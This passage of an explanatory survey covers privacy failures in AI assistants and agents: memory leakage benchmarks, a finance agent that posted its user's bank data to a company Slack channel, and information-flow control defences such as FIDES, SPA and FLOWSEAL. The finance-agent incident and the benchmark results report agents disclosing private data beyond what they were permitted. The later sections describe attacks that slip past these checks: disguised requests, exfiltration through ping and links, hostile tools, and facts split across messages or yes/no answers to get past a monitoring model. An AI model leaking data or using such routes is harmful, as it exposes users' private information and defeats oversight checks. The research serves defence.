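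Models can also often recognise an improper flow of information when asked directly. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 label which details each task needed and which should not be revealed. They relied on earlier research in which language models usually either agreed with people about what is private or were more cautious. The case for relying on the model therefore depends on whether it applies the same judgment while carrying out a task.

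### Writing messages with a full memory

To test this, Mireshghallah and colleagues wrote profiles for ten invented people. Each profile covered three life events, such as a promotion or an affair, and nine areas of life, including health, housing and money. They put all of a person's memories in the model's context, using ChatGPT's format, and asked it to write a message to one recipient, such as a loan officer. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, checked which details the message stated in full.

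GPT-5 labeled the details three times, each time with a different attitude to privacy, from very strict to unconcerned. The researchers scored only the details that got the same label all three times. An average task had about 7 necessary details and 84 inappropriate ones. The labels differed on about 56 others, so the test covers the clearer cases.

| Model | Details revealed inappropriately at least once | Necessary details shared |
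|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The first column counts a detail as leaked if it appears even once where it shouldn't, across all of a person's tasks and five runs of each, which is more than 200 messages in total. It therefore doesn't show how much a typical message leaks. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the details inappropriately after one task and 9.6% after 40. This total can only rise with more tasks, and the details go to different people, so no single recipient learns a quarter of someone's details.

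Running each task five times raised GPT-5's leak rate from 9.6% to 25.1%. The rate would have stayed at 9.6% if the same details had leaked every time, and would have reached about 40%, or 1 − (1 − 0.096)⁵, if every detail had an independent 9.6% chance of leaking in each run. The actual result is in between, so some details leak repeatedly and others only by chance. A user who asks for a second draft may therefore send out a different secret, and an operator who tests each task only once will miss many leaks.

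GPT-5 had itself labeled all these disclosures as inappropriate, so its failures seem to come more from not applying the norm while writing than from not knowing it. It usually picked the right subject but included too much about it. In messages to a university's financial aid office, it shared 81.7% of the necessary financial details but also 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. Some errors were much cruder, such as telling a landlord that the tenant's nursing licence was suspended or telling an emergency room the size of a withheld bonus.

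Mireshghallah and colleagues conclude that models leak less mainly by sharing less overall. GPT-4o fits this pattern, since it shared the fewest necessary details and revealed the fewest inappropriate ones. But GPT-5 shared nearly as many necessary details as Qwen3 32B while revealing about a third as many inappropriate ones, so models can also leak less by judging better what to share. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models did better only up to a certain size.

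Violations rose steadily as the researchers added inappropriate details to GPT-5's memory, while the share of necessary details it passed on stayed the same. A long-standing user therefore runs a greater risk than a new one. The test may overstate this risk for products that search their memory, because it put the whole memory in the context at once. It also used invented people, single messages and models that have since been replaced.

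Conversations give a model more chances to leak. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Lips*, had pairs of agents with CIMemories profiles discuss the same tasks. They measured the share of inappropriate details that leaked in each conversation, which better reflects a single exchange. In six-turn conversations, that share averaged 0.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.7% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With 84 inappropriate details, 4.7% would be about four. Leakage was up to three times as high over six turns as over one.

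The two studies found different effects from having a model reason step by step before it answers. In Mireshghallah and colleagues' test of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reasoning reduced violations, and the model still shared almost as many of the necessary details. In Sharma and colleagues' conversations, the reasoning versions of smaller Qwen3 models leaked slightly more but also shared more of what the task needed.

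### Memories that surface in unrelated conversations

A private detail can also turn up in text that only the user has seen. Suppose Ms Adeyemi asks an assistant to draft a speech for a colleague's retirement, and the draft alludes to her own depression. She is entitled to see this detail, so it hasn't leaked yet, but it will if she reads the speech aloud or forwards it without checking.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 cases like this, in which a memory from one part of a person's life had no bearing on the question. It ran each case three times and counted a failure if the memory clearly affected any of the answers. The median failure rate was 53%. It also included 100 cases in which the model should have used a memory, to catch models that avoid mistakes by ignoring the memory altogether. The table shows five of the models.

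| Model | Irrelevant memory affected an answer | Failed to use a relevant memory fully |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 91.0% | 12.0% |

These rates would be much lower in ordinary use. The researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept those that also made other models fail. When they randomly swapped memories between cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Models mostly failed when a theme or phrase seemed to connect the memory to the question.

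The differences between models are more informative. GPT-4o appears to reveal little in the first column, but it often failed to use its memory at all. Claude Opus 4.5 almost always used relevant memories and used irrelevant ones far less often than most models, which supports the view that a model can learn to tell them apart.

### Disclosure without an attacker

In October 2026, Business Insider published an account by Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, of setting up a personal finance agent. According to Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, Mac gave the agent read-only access to his bank accounts and told it to report only to him, in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, the agent instead posted the report to a channel called "Exec-team" in his company's Slack workspace. His colleagues could see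 his balance, his savings and his biggest expenses of the month. The head of product assumed he had meant to post the company's balance.

Nobody had attacked the agent, and Mac's instruction had named the right recipient, but the agent matched that name to the wrong channel. Even perfect judgment about who should see a bank balance would not have prevented this. Mac had connected the company's Slack to only one of his agents, but they all shared the same connections. Ancell (2026) reports in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* that the product was Grok Bot and that the agents ran on one shared cloud computer. A finance agent with its own connections and no access to Slack could not have made this mistake.

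*AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) measured how often agents send out too much, using 389 tasks on working copies of email, chat, calendar and other services filled with invented records. The agents had to find the information themselves, so they came across private facts alongside the ones they needed. No attacker was involved. A task counted as a leak if at least two of three judge models found a protected fact in what the agent finally sent or posted.

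Without added protection, GPT-5.4 leaked in 33.4% of tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 58.8%, and the average across five models was 46.8%. *CI-Work*, by Fu, Qin and colleagues, found similar violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9% in simulated office work.

Wang and Zhang's agents read far more protected facts than they leaked. On average, 79.2% of the protected facts entered the context, often in the same email or page as something the task required. This limits what an operator can achieve by restricting what the agent reads, because some useful records contain protected facts that the model then has to leave out.

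The leak rates come from scenarios that researchers wrote to test privacy, not from a random sample of office work, and no human had checked the judges' verdicts. But the test left out group conversations, in which a message may reach people who shouldn't see it, and Wang and Zhang think this probably made their rates too low.

### Instructions to protect privacy

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. In Wang and Zhang's tests, a general privacy instruction reduced the average leak rate only from 46.8% to 43.0%, though it did not make the agents less helpful. Stricter wording has more effect but makes the model less helpful. When Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to include only the absolute minimum, it revealed fewer inappropriate details but also left out more of the necessary ones. Pulipaka and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they told models to ignore memories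 by default. They got a better balance from a prompt that asked the model to sort memories by relevance before using them. An automated method had refined this prompt using examples of the models' mistakes.

Dong and colleagues tested how strict an instruction has to be to keep information private when an agent fills in a request to a third-party skill, an add-on that extends what the agent can do. The agent had to draft a product offer for an invented customer. The request form had fields for the customer's age, gender, income and occupation, and most runs included a memo claiming that the launch depended on filling them in. The researchers combined six levels of pressure with four levels of instruction and ran each combination once on each of five models, for a total of 120 runs.

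| Instruction | Runs that included a protected detail |
|---|---|
| None | 66.7% |
| Share as little as possible | 60.0% |
| Do not send these four details | 46.7% |
| Do not send them for this purpose, whatever a memo may claim | 26.7% |

Runs that leaked anything revealed an average of 3.25 of the four details. The strictest instruction prevented leaks in every run on two DeepSeek models, but three Claude models still leaked in 8 of their 18 runs. An operator who tested the wording only on DeepSeek would have missed those leaks.

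The samples are too small to rank the models, with only six runs for each model and instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared safest, leaking in 5 of its 24 runs, but 10 of its answers contained no request that the researchers' software could read. It leaked in 36% of the other 14. The software captured the requests before anyone received them, so the test shows what the models were ready to send.

These disclosures are hard for a user to notice because the agent can fill in the form and give a normal answer without mentioning the extra details. Many products show the user that answer but not the contents of the request.

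### Grouping memories by subject

Many assistants give the model its memories as one long list. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted such a list under headings such as health, work and money, without removing anything. A second model did the sorting and could add its own headings. The note on Ms Adeyemi's medication would appear under health, and her preference for mornings under schedule.

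On the PersistBench cases, this reduced the rate at which irrelevant memories affected an answer by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models, from 56.2%. The models also failed to use relevant memories slightly less often, with the rate falling from 23.3% to 20.7%. With a fixed set of eleven headings, the effect of irrelevant memories fell by only 5.7 points, and the models became slightly worse at using relevant ones.

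Removing poor matches before the model sees them prevents more mistakes but makes the model miss relevant memories much more often. When Hannoon and colleagues kept only memories with a similarity of at least 0.5 to the question, the failure rate fell to 24.4%, but the models failed to use relevant memories in 71.3% of cases. Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model choose the memories instead. This reduced the influence of irrelevant memories from 50% to 31% and raised failures to recall useful ones only from 19% to 27%.

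Headings help most when a memory clearly belongs to one subject. "Can't drive after taking her evening medication", for example, belongs under both health and schedule, and a scheduler might need to know that she can't drive but not that she takes medication. The tests also used at most 16 memories per question, far fewer than a long-standing user would have.

### A second model that checks each message

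Wang and Zhang also tested a separate auditing model. After each batch of reading, the auditor lists the information the agent has found and records the five parameters of contextual integrity for each item. Before the agent sends anything, the auditor lets each item through, replaces it with something vaguer or blocks it. The table compares leak rates with no protection, with the general instruction and with this audit.

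| Agent's model | No protection | Privacy instruction | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.4% | 27.1% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.8% | 53.9% | 19.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.8% | 52.1% | 18.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 46.5% | 44.5% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.3% | 37.6% | 18.1% |

The audit reduced the average leak rate to 17.8% and barely changed average helpfulness, which went from 2.60 to 2.59 out of 3. But in some tasks, the auditor replaced so many details that the message no longer answered the question.

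GPT-5.4 was the auditor in every row, which explains why the agents ended up with similar rates. With a weaker auditor, leakage rose by 6 to 10 percentage points. The clinic could therefore use a cheap model to do the work and a stronger one to check it, but it would have to pay for both.

Wang and Zhang also varied what the auditor checked. When it checked only whether an item identified someone other than the user, the average leak rate was 26.5%. The rate fell to 19.7% when it checked whether the task needed the item, and to 17.8% when it checked whether the whole flow was appropriate. This supports the argument that a rule about one type of information is too crude, although most of the improvement came from checking what the task needed. The same questions had much less effect as instructions to the agent itself, which still leaked in 40.7% of tasks on average.

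The auditor can stop leaks only of facts it lists, and under the contextual integrity question it missed 29.5% of the protected facts that the agents read. It is also a language model reading the same text as the agent, so an attacker who can mislead one may be able to mislead both.

### Training an agent to act the same either way

An agent can reveal a fact without stating it. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou et al., 2026) describes a shopping agent whose user had mentioned a spouse's gender transition. The agent told the shop's assistant that the customer was "going through a personal transition". A judge looking for the private fact would pass this sentence, even though the shop learns something about the customer from it.

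He and colleagues therefore measure what an observer could infer. They create two versions of a task that differ only in a private fact the task doesn't need, run the agent on one of them, and have an observer guess which version it was from everything the shop could see. The observer's advantage is

advantage = |2 × Pr(correct guess) − 1|

An advantage of 0 means the observer does no better than a coin toss, and 1 means it is always right or always wrong. When the agent used the small model Qwen3-8B, the observer's advantage was 0.56, which corresponds to 78% correct guesses. A privacy instruction did not help, and the advantage with it was 0.62. Even in runs where a disclosure judge found no disclosure, the advantage was as high as 0.29.

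An advantage of 0 would be close to non-interference, with a private fact in place of another user's actions. He and colleagues trained the agent towards this by subtracting a penalty from its reward for completing the task:

reward = task success − λ × ℓ

ℓ = log Pr(what the observer saw | true fact) − log Pr(what the observer saw | altered fact)

The number λ sets how much privacy counts, and the software keeps ℓ between zero and a fixed maximum. Suppose the clinic's scheduler asks for a quiet waiting room in 30% of its requests for patients who take medication for depression and 10% of those for patients who take it for hay fever. When it makes that request for a patient with depression, ℓ is log(0.3/0.1), or about 1.1, and the scheduler loses reward even though the message doesn't mention health.

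In tasks that required the agent to deal with the shop's assistant, training reduced the observer's advantage from 0.809 to 0.031, or from about 90% correct guesses to about 52%. Task success rose from 58.6% to 83.8%. An earlier training method that covered only the agent's search queries left the advantage at 0.863, because the agent still revealed the fact in its messages. Rewarding the agent for not mentioning the fact also failed. The agent soon stopped naming it, but the advantage reached zero only when the agent stopped answering the shop's assistant at all.

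These are the largest gains of any method here, but the researchers had already decided which facts each task needed. A deployed agent has to decide this for every request, and models failed at this in CIMemories. The experiments also used a small model in simulated shopping and messaging, and the method requires access to the model's weights. Small differences can add up over repeated sessions. He and colleagues' upper limit on the advantage grows with the square root of the number of sessions, so the limit is ten times as high for a shop that has dealt with the same agent 100 times as for one that has dealt with it once.

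### Fine-tuning that weakens discretion

A model that keeps information private may stop doing so after further training, even on harmless data. For *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful answers: one in which the assistant asked the user before looking in emails or files for more information, and one in which it used whatever it could reach without asking. None of the answers violated anyone's privacy, since an office assistant may reasonably read its user's email.

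The researchers fine-tuned copies of six models on each set of answers and then tested them on unrelated privacy scenarios. The models trained to ask before using information lost less than 1.5% of their accuracy. Those trained to use it without asking lost an average of 70.2%, which would reduce a score of 90% to about 27%. On CIMemories, they lost an average of 15%. They had apparently learned a general habit of using any information available to them, even where it was inappropriate.

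Real training data had a smaller effect in the same direction. Fine-tuning on customer-support conversations reduced accuracy on the privacy scenarios by 17.1% for GPT-4o mini and 18.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Fine-tuning on empathetic conversations reduced it by 24.3% and 20.4%. Fine-tuning on school maths problems had almost no effect, so the cause is the behaviour that the examples reinforce, not fine-tuning itself.

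In the main privacy test, models had to choose the right option in a described situation, so a 70% loss of accuracy doesn't mean a deployed agent would leak 70% more. The test also covered only five older OpenAI models and the small open model Llama 3 8B. But the comparison between the two sets of answers is strong, because the requests were identical and only the assistant's attitude to information differed.

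An operator would probably not notice the change. After training on the support and empathy conversations, the models' scores on a standard test of harmful behaviour changed by at most 2%, and their general knowledge scores stayed the same or improved. If a clinic fine-tuned its scheduling assistant on friendly, efficient conversations with patients, the assistant could pass all the clinic's usual checks and still be worse at keeping information private. The clinic would need to repeat the privacy tests on the fine-tuned model, because the provider's results apply only to the original.

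## Information-flow control outside the model

The clinic can use ordinary software, rather than the model, to track what the scheduler has read and stop a message if its contents may not go to the recipient. This technique is called information-flow control, and Dorothy Denning published the mathematical model behind current systems in 1976.

Information-flow control restricts where data may go after it has been read, whereas access control restricts only who may read it. Memory isolation is a form of access control, so it doesn't restrict what an agent does with a record after reading it. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), Microsoft expects to release another access control in January 2027, which will keep classified files and emails out of its Cowork assistant's answers. Such a control can't help when an agent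 needs a file for one part of a task but must keep it out of another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, recommends using both kinds of control and treating the model as untrusted.

### Labels and how they combine

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes the company's prototypes, divides the method into three steps. Software labels each piece of data the agent receives, passes the labels on to anything the agent produces from that data, and checks them before each tool call.

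The labels have an order. The simplest scheme has two, with public ⊑ private, which means that public data may flow to a private place but private data may not flow to a public one. In a finer scheme that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, each label is the set of people allowed to read the data. Anything the agent derives from two sources gets a label at least as strict as both. With sets of readers, that is the intersection:

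readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The agent may send data to a destination only if everyone who can see the destination is an allowed reader:

viewers(destination) ⊆ readers(data)

The audience rule makes the same comparison before a record enters the context, while this check applies to what leaves it. For example, the clinic's agent might read a public calendar of opening hours and then Ms Adeyemi's diagnosis.

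| Step | Who may read the new data | Who may receive what the agent writes next |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the calendar | Everyone | Everyone |
| Reads the diagnosis | Ms Adeyemi, her doctor | Ms Adeyemi, her doctor |
| Emails the doctor | – | Allowed |
| Emails the booking company | – | Blocked, because the company is not an allowed reader |

As with the audience rule, a persuasive message can't change the result, because the software only compares sets of people.

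The same check can catch accidents. Microsoft gives the example of Alex, whose agent answers his email. Priya has sent Alex early sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has also emailed him. Once the agent has read both emails, its context has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in, the agent could send the reply automatically.

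A second label records integrity, meaning how far the agent can trust the data. Text from a public web page is untrusted, and so is anything the agent derives from it. A rule that stops untrusted data from triggering a payment or an email protects against prompt injection, while the confidentiality rule limits what an attacker can steal through an injected instruction.

### Over-labelling and authorised release

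The software would block the email to the booking company even if it contained only the clinic's opening hours. A language model processes all its input together, so the software can't tell which parts influenced a sentence and has to assume that all of them did. The label can therefore only get stricter as the agent reads. If the agent then read a record that only Mr Lind and the doctor may see, it could no longer write to either patient.

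In Paul's attack on the Claude app, a strict system would have stopped Claude from spelling out Paul's name through links, but it would also have stopped Claude from opening any other outside page. Claude's summary of the user is in every conversation, so the system would label the context private from the first message.

Practical systems therefore need declassification, an authorised release that relaxes a label. For example, Ms Adeyemi could agree to send her diagnosis to an anaesthetist. The system also has to prevent an attacker from triggering a release. A sample policy from Microsoft lets an agent send a message to a Teams channel if the agent's context is trusted or every member of the channel may read the contents. Otherwise the software prompts the user.

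The policy assumes that a release from a trusted context is intentional. No one had attacked the finance agent that posted Shane Mac's bank balance to his company's Slack, so if its context contained only trusted data, the policy would have allowed the post. Checking the channel's members in every case would have caught the mistake, but it would also have required approval for more messages.

### FIDES: data the planning model doesn't read

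FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, reduces over-labelling by keeping restricted data away from the model that plans the task. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the current context, the software stores the data and shows the model only a name for it. The model can use that name in a tool call, and the software fills in the contents. This would let the clinic's scheduler forward a diagnosis to the doctor without reading it, and still write to the booking company afterwards.

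Sometimes the planning model needs a fact from the hidden data, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can give the email to a second model that has no tools and restrict its answer to yes or no. A policy can let the planning model read that answer because a yes or no carries at most one bit of information, too little to hold an instruction or a medical note.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks used to test whether hostile text can redirect an agent. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

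| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Adding checks to an ordinary agent kept it from completing most Slack and banking tasks. FIDES recovered part of the loss, completing 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with checks. With the stronger model o1, the difference was 16 points. FIDES did worse on travel tasks, where the policies allowed most of the necessary actions and GPT-4o worked poorly with hidden data.

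The experiment provides more evidence about prompt injection than about secrecy. FIDES can hide data for either reason, but here it hid only untrusted data, so the results don't show how much work stops when private records make the context private. The fields the researchers marked as untrusted were also exactly the ones the benchmark's attacks used, whereas a real operator has to label data without knowing where an attack will come from.

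### SPA: labels that last between requests

An agent with long-term memory also has to save the labels along with the data. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and receives a request to pay it on Tuesday. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number, the agent could carry out the right steps and still pay the wrong person.

SPA stores each result with its confidentiality and integrity labels and restores those labels when a later task retrieves the result. The planning model sees only a description of the stored result, including its format, what it represents and which request produced it. The model uses this description to write a complete plan before any tool runs, and nothing a tool returns can change that plan. Software then follows the labels through every step and rejects the plan if any step breaks a rule.

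The researchers tested SPA with the small model GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo and on a version that splits each task into linked requests. Turning on the label checks reduced the share of successful attacks from 0.4% to zero on single requests and from 0.3% to 0.2% on linked ones. SPA had rejected the plan in two of the remaining runs counted as successful attacks. But when there was no attack, the checks also reduced the share of tasks completed, from 53.0% to 29.0% on single requests and from 62.5% to 35.3% on linked ones.

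The drawback is clear, but the benefit is barely measurable because planning before reading anything had already stopped nearly every attack. Even when the researchers showed the planning model the stored contents, attacks succeeded only 0.6% of the time. The attack was also a weak test of instructions that lie dormant in memory, as Girrens and Wang acknowledge.

Most of the lost tasks failed because they needed outside data for an important action, such as paying the amount on an invoice. A blanket rule against untrusted data forbids this even when the invoice is genuine. The labels made the memory only slightly harder to use. When an earlier request had stored the necessary result, later plans retrieved it 89.9% of the time with the checks and 95.4% without them.

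### FLOWSEAL and the attacks that talk around a check

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) studied cases where an outsider asks a personal agent for someone else's private information. The outsider cannot access the agent's memory and makes only ordinary requests, without hidden instructions or hostile tools.

The strongest published defence examined is a prompt that gives the model a fixed procedure for handling requests for information. The model must check who is asking, request consent from the person concerned and wait for a genuine reply. An automated search developed this prompt by repeatedly attacking it and repairing the weaknesses. But the procedure starts only if the model recognises a request for information in text that the attacker wrote, so an attacker can avoid the identity check by making the request look like something else.

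The researchers built three attacks on this weakness:

- The attacker invites the agent to contribute to a shared document, so disclosing the information looks like collaboration.
- The attacker supplies a list of true and false claims about the person and asks the agent to delete the errors. The claims that remain are true, although the agent has written nothing private. The attacker has to guess the true claims well enough to include them.
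- The attacker makes a request in one channel and arranges for the information to appear in another, so that the agent doesn't connect the two.

Against the fixed procedure, these attacks leaked 43.8–75.6% of the sensitive items, compared with 1.9–3.0% for attacks found by the automated search. The table gives the share of items each attack leaked and how often the agent completed harmless tasks. The tests ran DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent in 105 scenarios, three times each.

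| Defence | Shared document | List of claims | Separate channels | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to verify consent | 31.8% | 54.7% | 13.3% | 75.9% |
| Fixed consent procedure | 52.2% | 75.6% | 43.8% | 44.7% |
| Procedure after another round of search | 51.8% | 69.7% | 39.7% | 60.7% |
| Instruction to consider privacy norms | 89.9% | 67.7% | 43.8% | 56.8% |
| Model that filters outgoing messages | 62.2% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 25.1% |
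| FLOWSEAL | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 72.4% |

The fixed procedure did better than simple consent instructions against the older attacks but worse against all three new ones. Strengthening a prompt against known attacks therefore did not guarantee that it would resist unfamiliar ones.

FLOWSEAL, the researchers' own defence, moves the check to the agent's tool calls. The operator first registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people allowed to receive it. Software called an interceptor then tracks which records the agent reads and examines every call that writes or shares something. It lets data go to approved recipients and blocks data going to known bad ones. For any other recipient, it sends the proposed text and the protected records to a separate language model, which returns only "safe" or "blocked". After a block, the agent can ask the owner for permission.

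The shared document no longer helps the attacker, because writing in it requires a tool call whatever the agent believes the task to be. The separate model never reads the attacker's conversation, so it doesn't see the story that misled the agent. Across all eight sets of attacks, including five from earlier work, FLOWSEAL leaked 0–3.3% of items. It also worked with two other models as the agent. On real Gmail and Notion accounts, the list attack leaked 34.7% of items under a defence that only advised the agent, and none under FLOWSEAL, although this test counted only leaks that repeated the exact wording. With FLOWSEAL, each run cost about 1.7 cents more and took 37% longer than with no defence.

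The 72.4% for harmless tasks covers only requests that needed no private information. In a separate test of legitimate requests where the owner would consent if asked, FLOWSEAL delivered 32.7% of the items, while the three consent prompts delivered 61.0–66.6%. This was mainly because FLOWSEAL's agent asked for consent less often. At the clinic, an anaesthetist might not receive a medication list that Ms Adeyemi was willing to share.

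Shim and colleagues did not test FLOWSEAL against FIDES. They write that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model, but in the design Costa and colleagues describe, separate software checks each tool call. If the sets of readers are correct, that check should also stop a diagnosis from being written to a document the attacker can read.

### Whether the labels are right

Shim and colleagues prove that FLOWSEAL never sends anything derived from a protected record to an unauthorised recipient unless the separate model wrongly outputs "safe". They assume that the records are labelled correctly and that every outgoing call passes through the interceptor.

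A fact that nobody registers gets no protection. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes a similar gap in the version of FIDES in the company's software. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats the tool's data as trusted and public. The opposite default would be safer but would block more work until someone had labeled every tool.

Even careful labelling may not settle who should know a fact. Software can use an email's recipient list to determine who may read it, but the list doesn't show what someone mentioned in the email, such as Ms Adeyemi's brother, would allow. Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyFlow*, argue that no fixed rule can cover every such context. In their 986 test sequences, the agent had to infer from surrounding messages who could know each sensitive fact. Depending on the model, unprotected agents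 avoided violations in 13.0% to 52.9% of the sequences.

Before the agent acts, their remedy has a model work out where each fact came from and what the recipient could deduce, which raised those shares by 22 to 55 percentage points. Neither memory isolation nor labels on single facts can prevent such deductions. But the main tests included no attackers, and an attacker's message could mislead a model that reasons about it. An operator might get some of the benefits of both approaches by having a model propose labels when data arrives and software enforce them later, though none of these studies tried this.

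### Whether the software covers every way out

Information-flow control fails if even one route out of the system is unchecked. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown sites, but not before running "ping", which tests whether a computer is reachable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how hidden instructions could make the assistant ping an address that contained a secret. Looking up that address sent the secret to the attacker's server.

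Covering every route is easier if the agent has few of them. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes running the company's automated agents in a container behind a firewall, where tool calls pass through one gateway and model requests through another. The clinic could similarly route all of the scheduler's calls through one program that checks labels.

An agent's actions can also reveal a private fact that isn't in its messages, as when the scheduler asks for a quiet waiting room. FIDES doesn't prevent this. Costa and colleagues explain that full non-interference would rule out nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything private. SPA does check choices written into its plans. If a step depends on a private fact, the software labels the step private and rejects the plan if that step contacts someone who isn't allowed to know the fact.

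FLOWSEAL's tests also assume honest tools and no prompt injection, so they don't show how well it would stop SPORE, in which a hostile tool injects instructions and receives the data itself. A strict label on Ms Adeyemi's records should keep them from reaching the booking service, unless the clinic has approved that service to receive everything.

### Whether the release decision is reliable

Shim and colleagues removed FLOWSEAL's parts one at a time and measured leakage under the shared-document attack.

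| Version | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Without privacy instructions for the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| Without the interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Separate model replaced by "always allow" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Separate model replaced by "always block" | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The last row shows the most extreme over-labelling. Every recipient in these scenarios was unknown and no owner answered requests for permission, so the labels alone would have stopped all the agent's useful work. FLOWSEAL's usefulness and most of its protection depend on the separate model's judgment.

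The researchers say that the agent's privacy instructions are not critical to security, but leakage rose from 0.5% to 8.8% without them. The separate model must therefore have missed disclosures that a well-instructed agent would not have attempted. Some items were still scored as leaks when the software blocked everything sent to unknown recipients, so either the data got out another way or the scoring model made mistakes.

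Hiding the attacker's conversation from the separate model removes the easiest way to mislead it. But the model still reads the proposed message, and an attacker may be able to influence the wording. Shim and colleagues report that the model sometimes misses paraphrases and blocks harmless text that only mentions a record. They also warn that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each look safe alone.

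FIDES's yes-or-no answers give a firmer limit because software can enforce the format without interpreting the contents. But the limit applies to each answer separately, and twenty answers can distinguish 2²⁰ (about a million) possibilities, enough to reveal a six-digit code. An operator would also have to limit the number of answers.

### Labels on records and labels on sessions

The simplest system keeps one label for the whole session and tightens it as the agent reads. This is easy to check but over-labels the most. In Microsoft's version of FIDES, once an untrusted item enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer removes that item.

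Labels on individual records let an agent share some records and withhold others. Suppose the booking company may know that Ms Adeyemi prefers mornings but not which medication she takes. If the software keeps both records hidden from the model under separate labels, the scheduler can send the first and withhold the second. Once the model has read both, anything it writes gets the stricter label, so the scheduler can't send it to the booking company. Costa and colleagues mention a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that tries to avoid this by finding which inputs influenced an answer and generating the answer again from only those, so that the new answer needs only their labels.

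Labels on individual records are also better suited to long-term memory, because records outlast sessions. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system for agents in which each memory keeps its own label over time. In *Judging Before Propagation*, Wu, Delattre and Cao (2026) extend the idea to teams of agents by deciding which agents may receive each memory. For example, a diagnosis might go from the scheduling agent to the doctor's agent but not to the billing agent. Their software can withhold the diagnosis from the start because the billing agent comes later in the plan, or release it and then remove it before it reaches the billing agent.

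In 144 invented cases with one or two compromised agents, this reduced unauthorised disclosures by 85.8–94.1% compared with checking each transfer separately. The agents kept at least 93.6% of their accuracy. The software still has to recognise the diagnosis in a free-text message to remove it. Wu and colleagues also assume that the plan doesn't change during the task.

### Use in products

Deployed products so far use only parts of this method, and several of these uses are experimental. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, in May 2026 as an experimental feature that is off by default. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a programming assistant, has an experimental setting that keeps one label for the whole context, but Microsoft reports that it doesn't yet cover all tools.

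GitHub also uses integrity labels in Agentic Workflows, its service for running agents on code repositories. The labels keep comments by unknown users away from an agent that should read only approved text. According to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, the service also labels data from private repositories but doesn't yet use those labels to block anything. They therefore don't stop an agent from copying private code into a public comment, although the service's firewall and limits on output reduce the risk.

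Wider use depends on tools supplying labels in a common format. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard. GitHub and OpenAI have proposed adding trust and sensitivity labels to the protocol, but the proposal was still a draft in March 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Microsoft has built a gateway that adds labels for tools that don't supply them, but a developer has to write the labelling rules for each tool.

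## Copies outside the memory store: caches, summaries and shared links

The label on Ms Adeyemi's medication note controls who can retrieve that record. It doesn't control the copy that the model server keeps after processing her request, or the sentence about her medication that a background process writes into a summary. If she sends her brother a public link to the conversation, the linked page is another copy. Each of these is handled by different software, which has its own rules about who can access the data and how long it lasts.

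### How a shared cache reveals a prompt

When a request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, a server can reuse the results saved in its KV cache for that text and process only the rest. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) reports that this cuts the wait for the first token by up to 73%.

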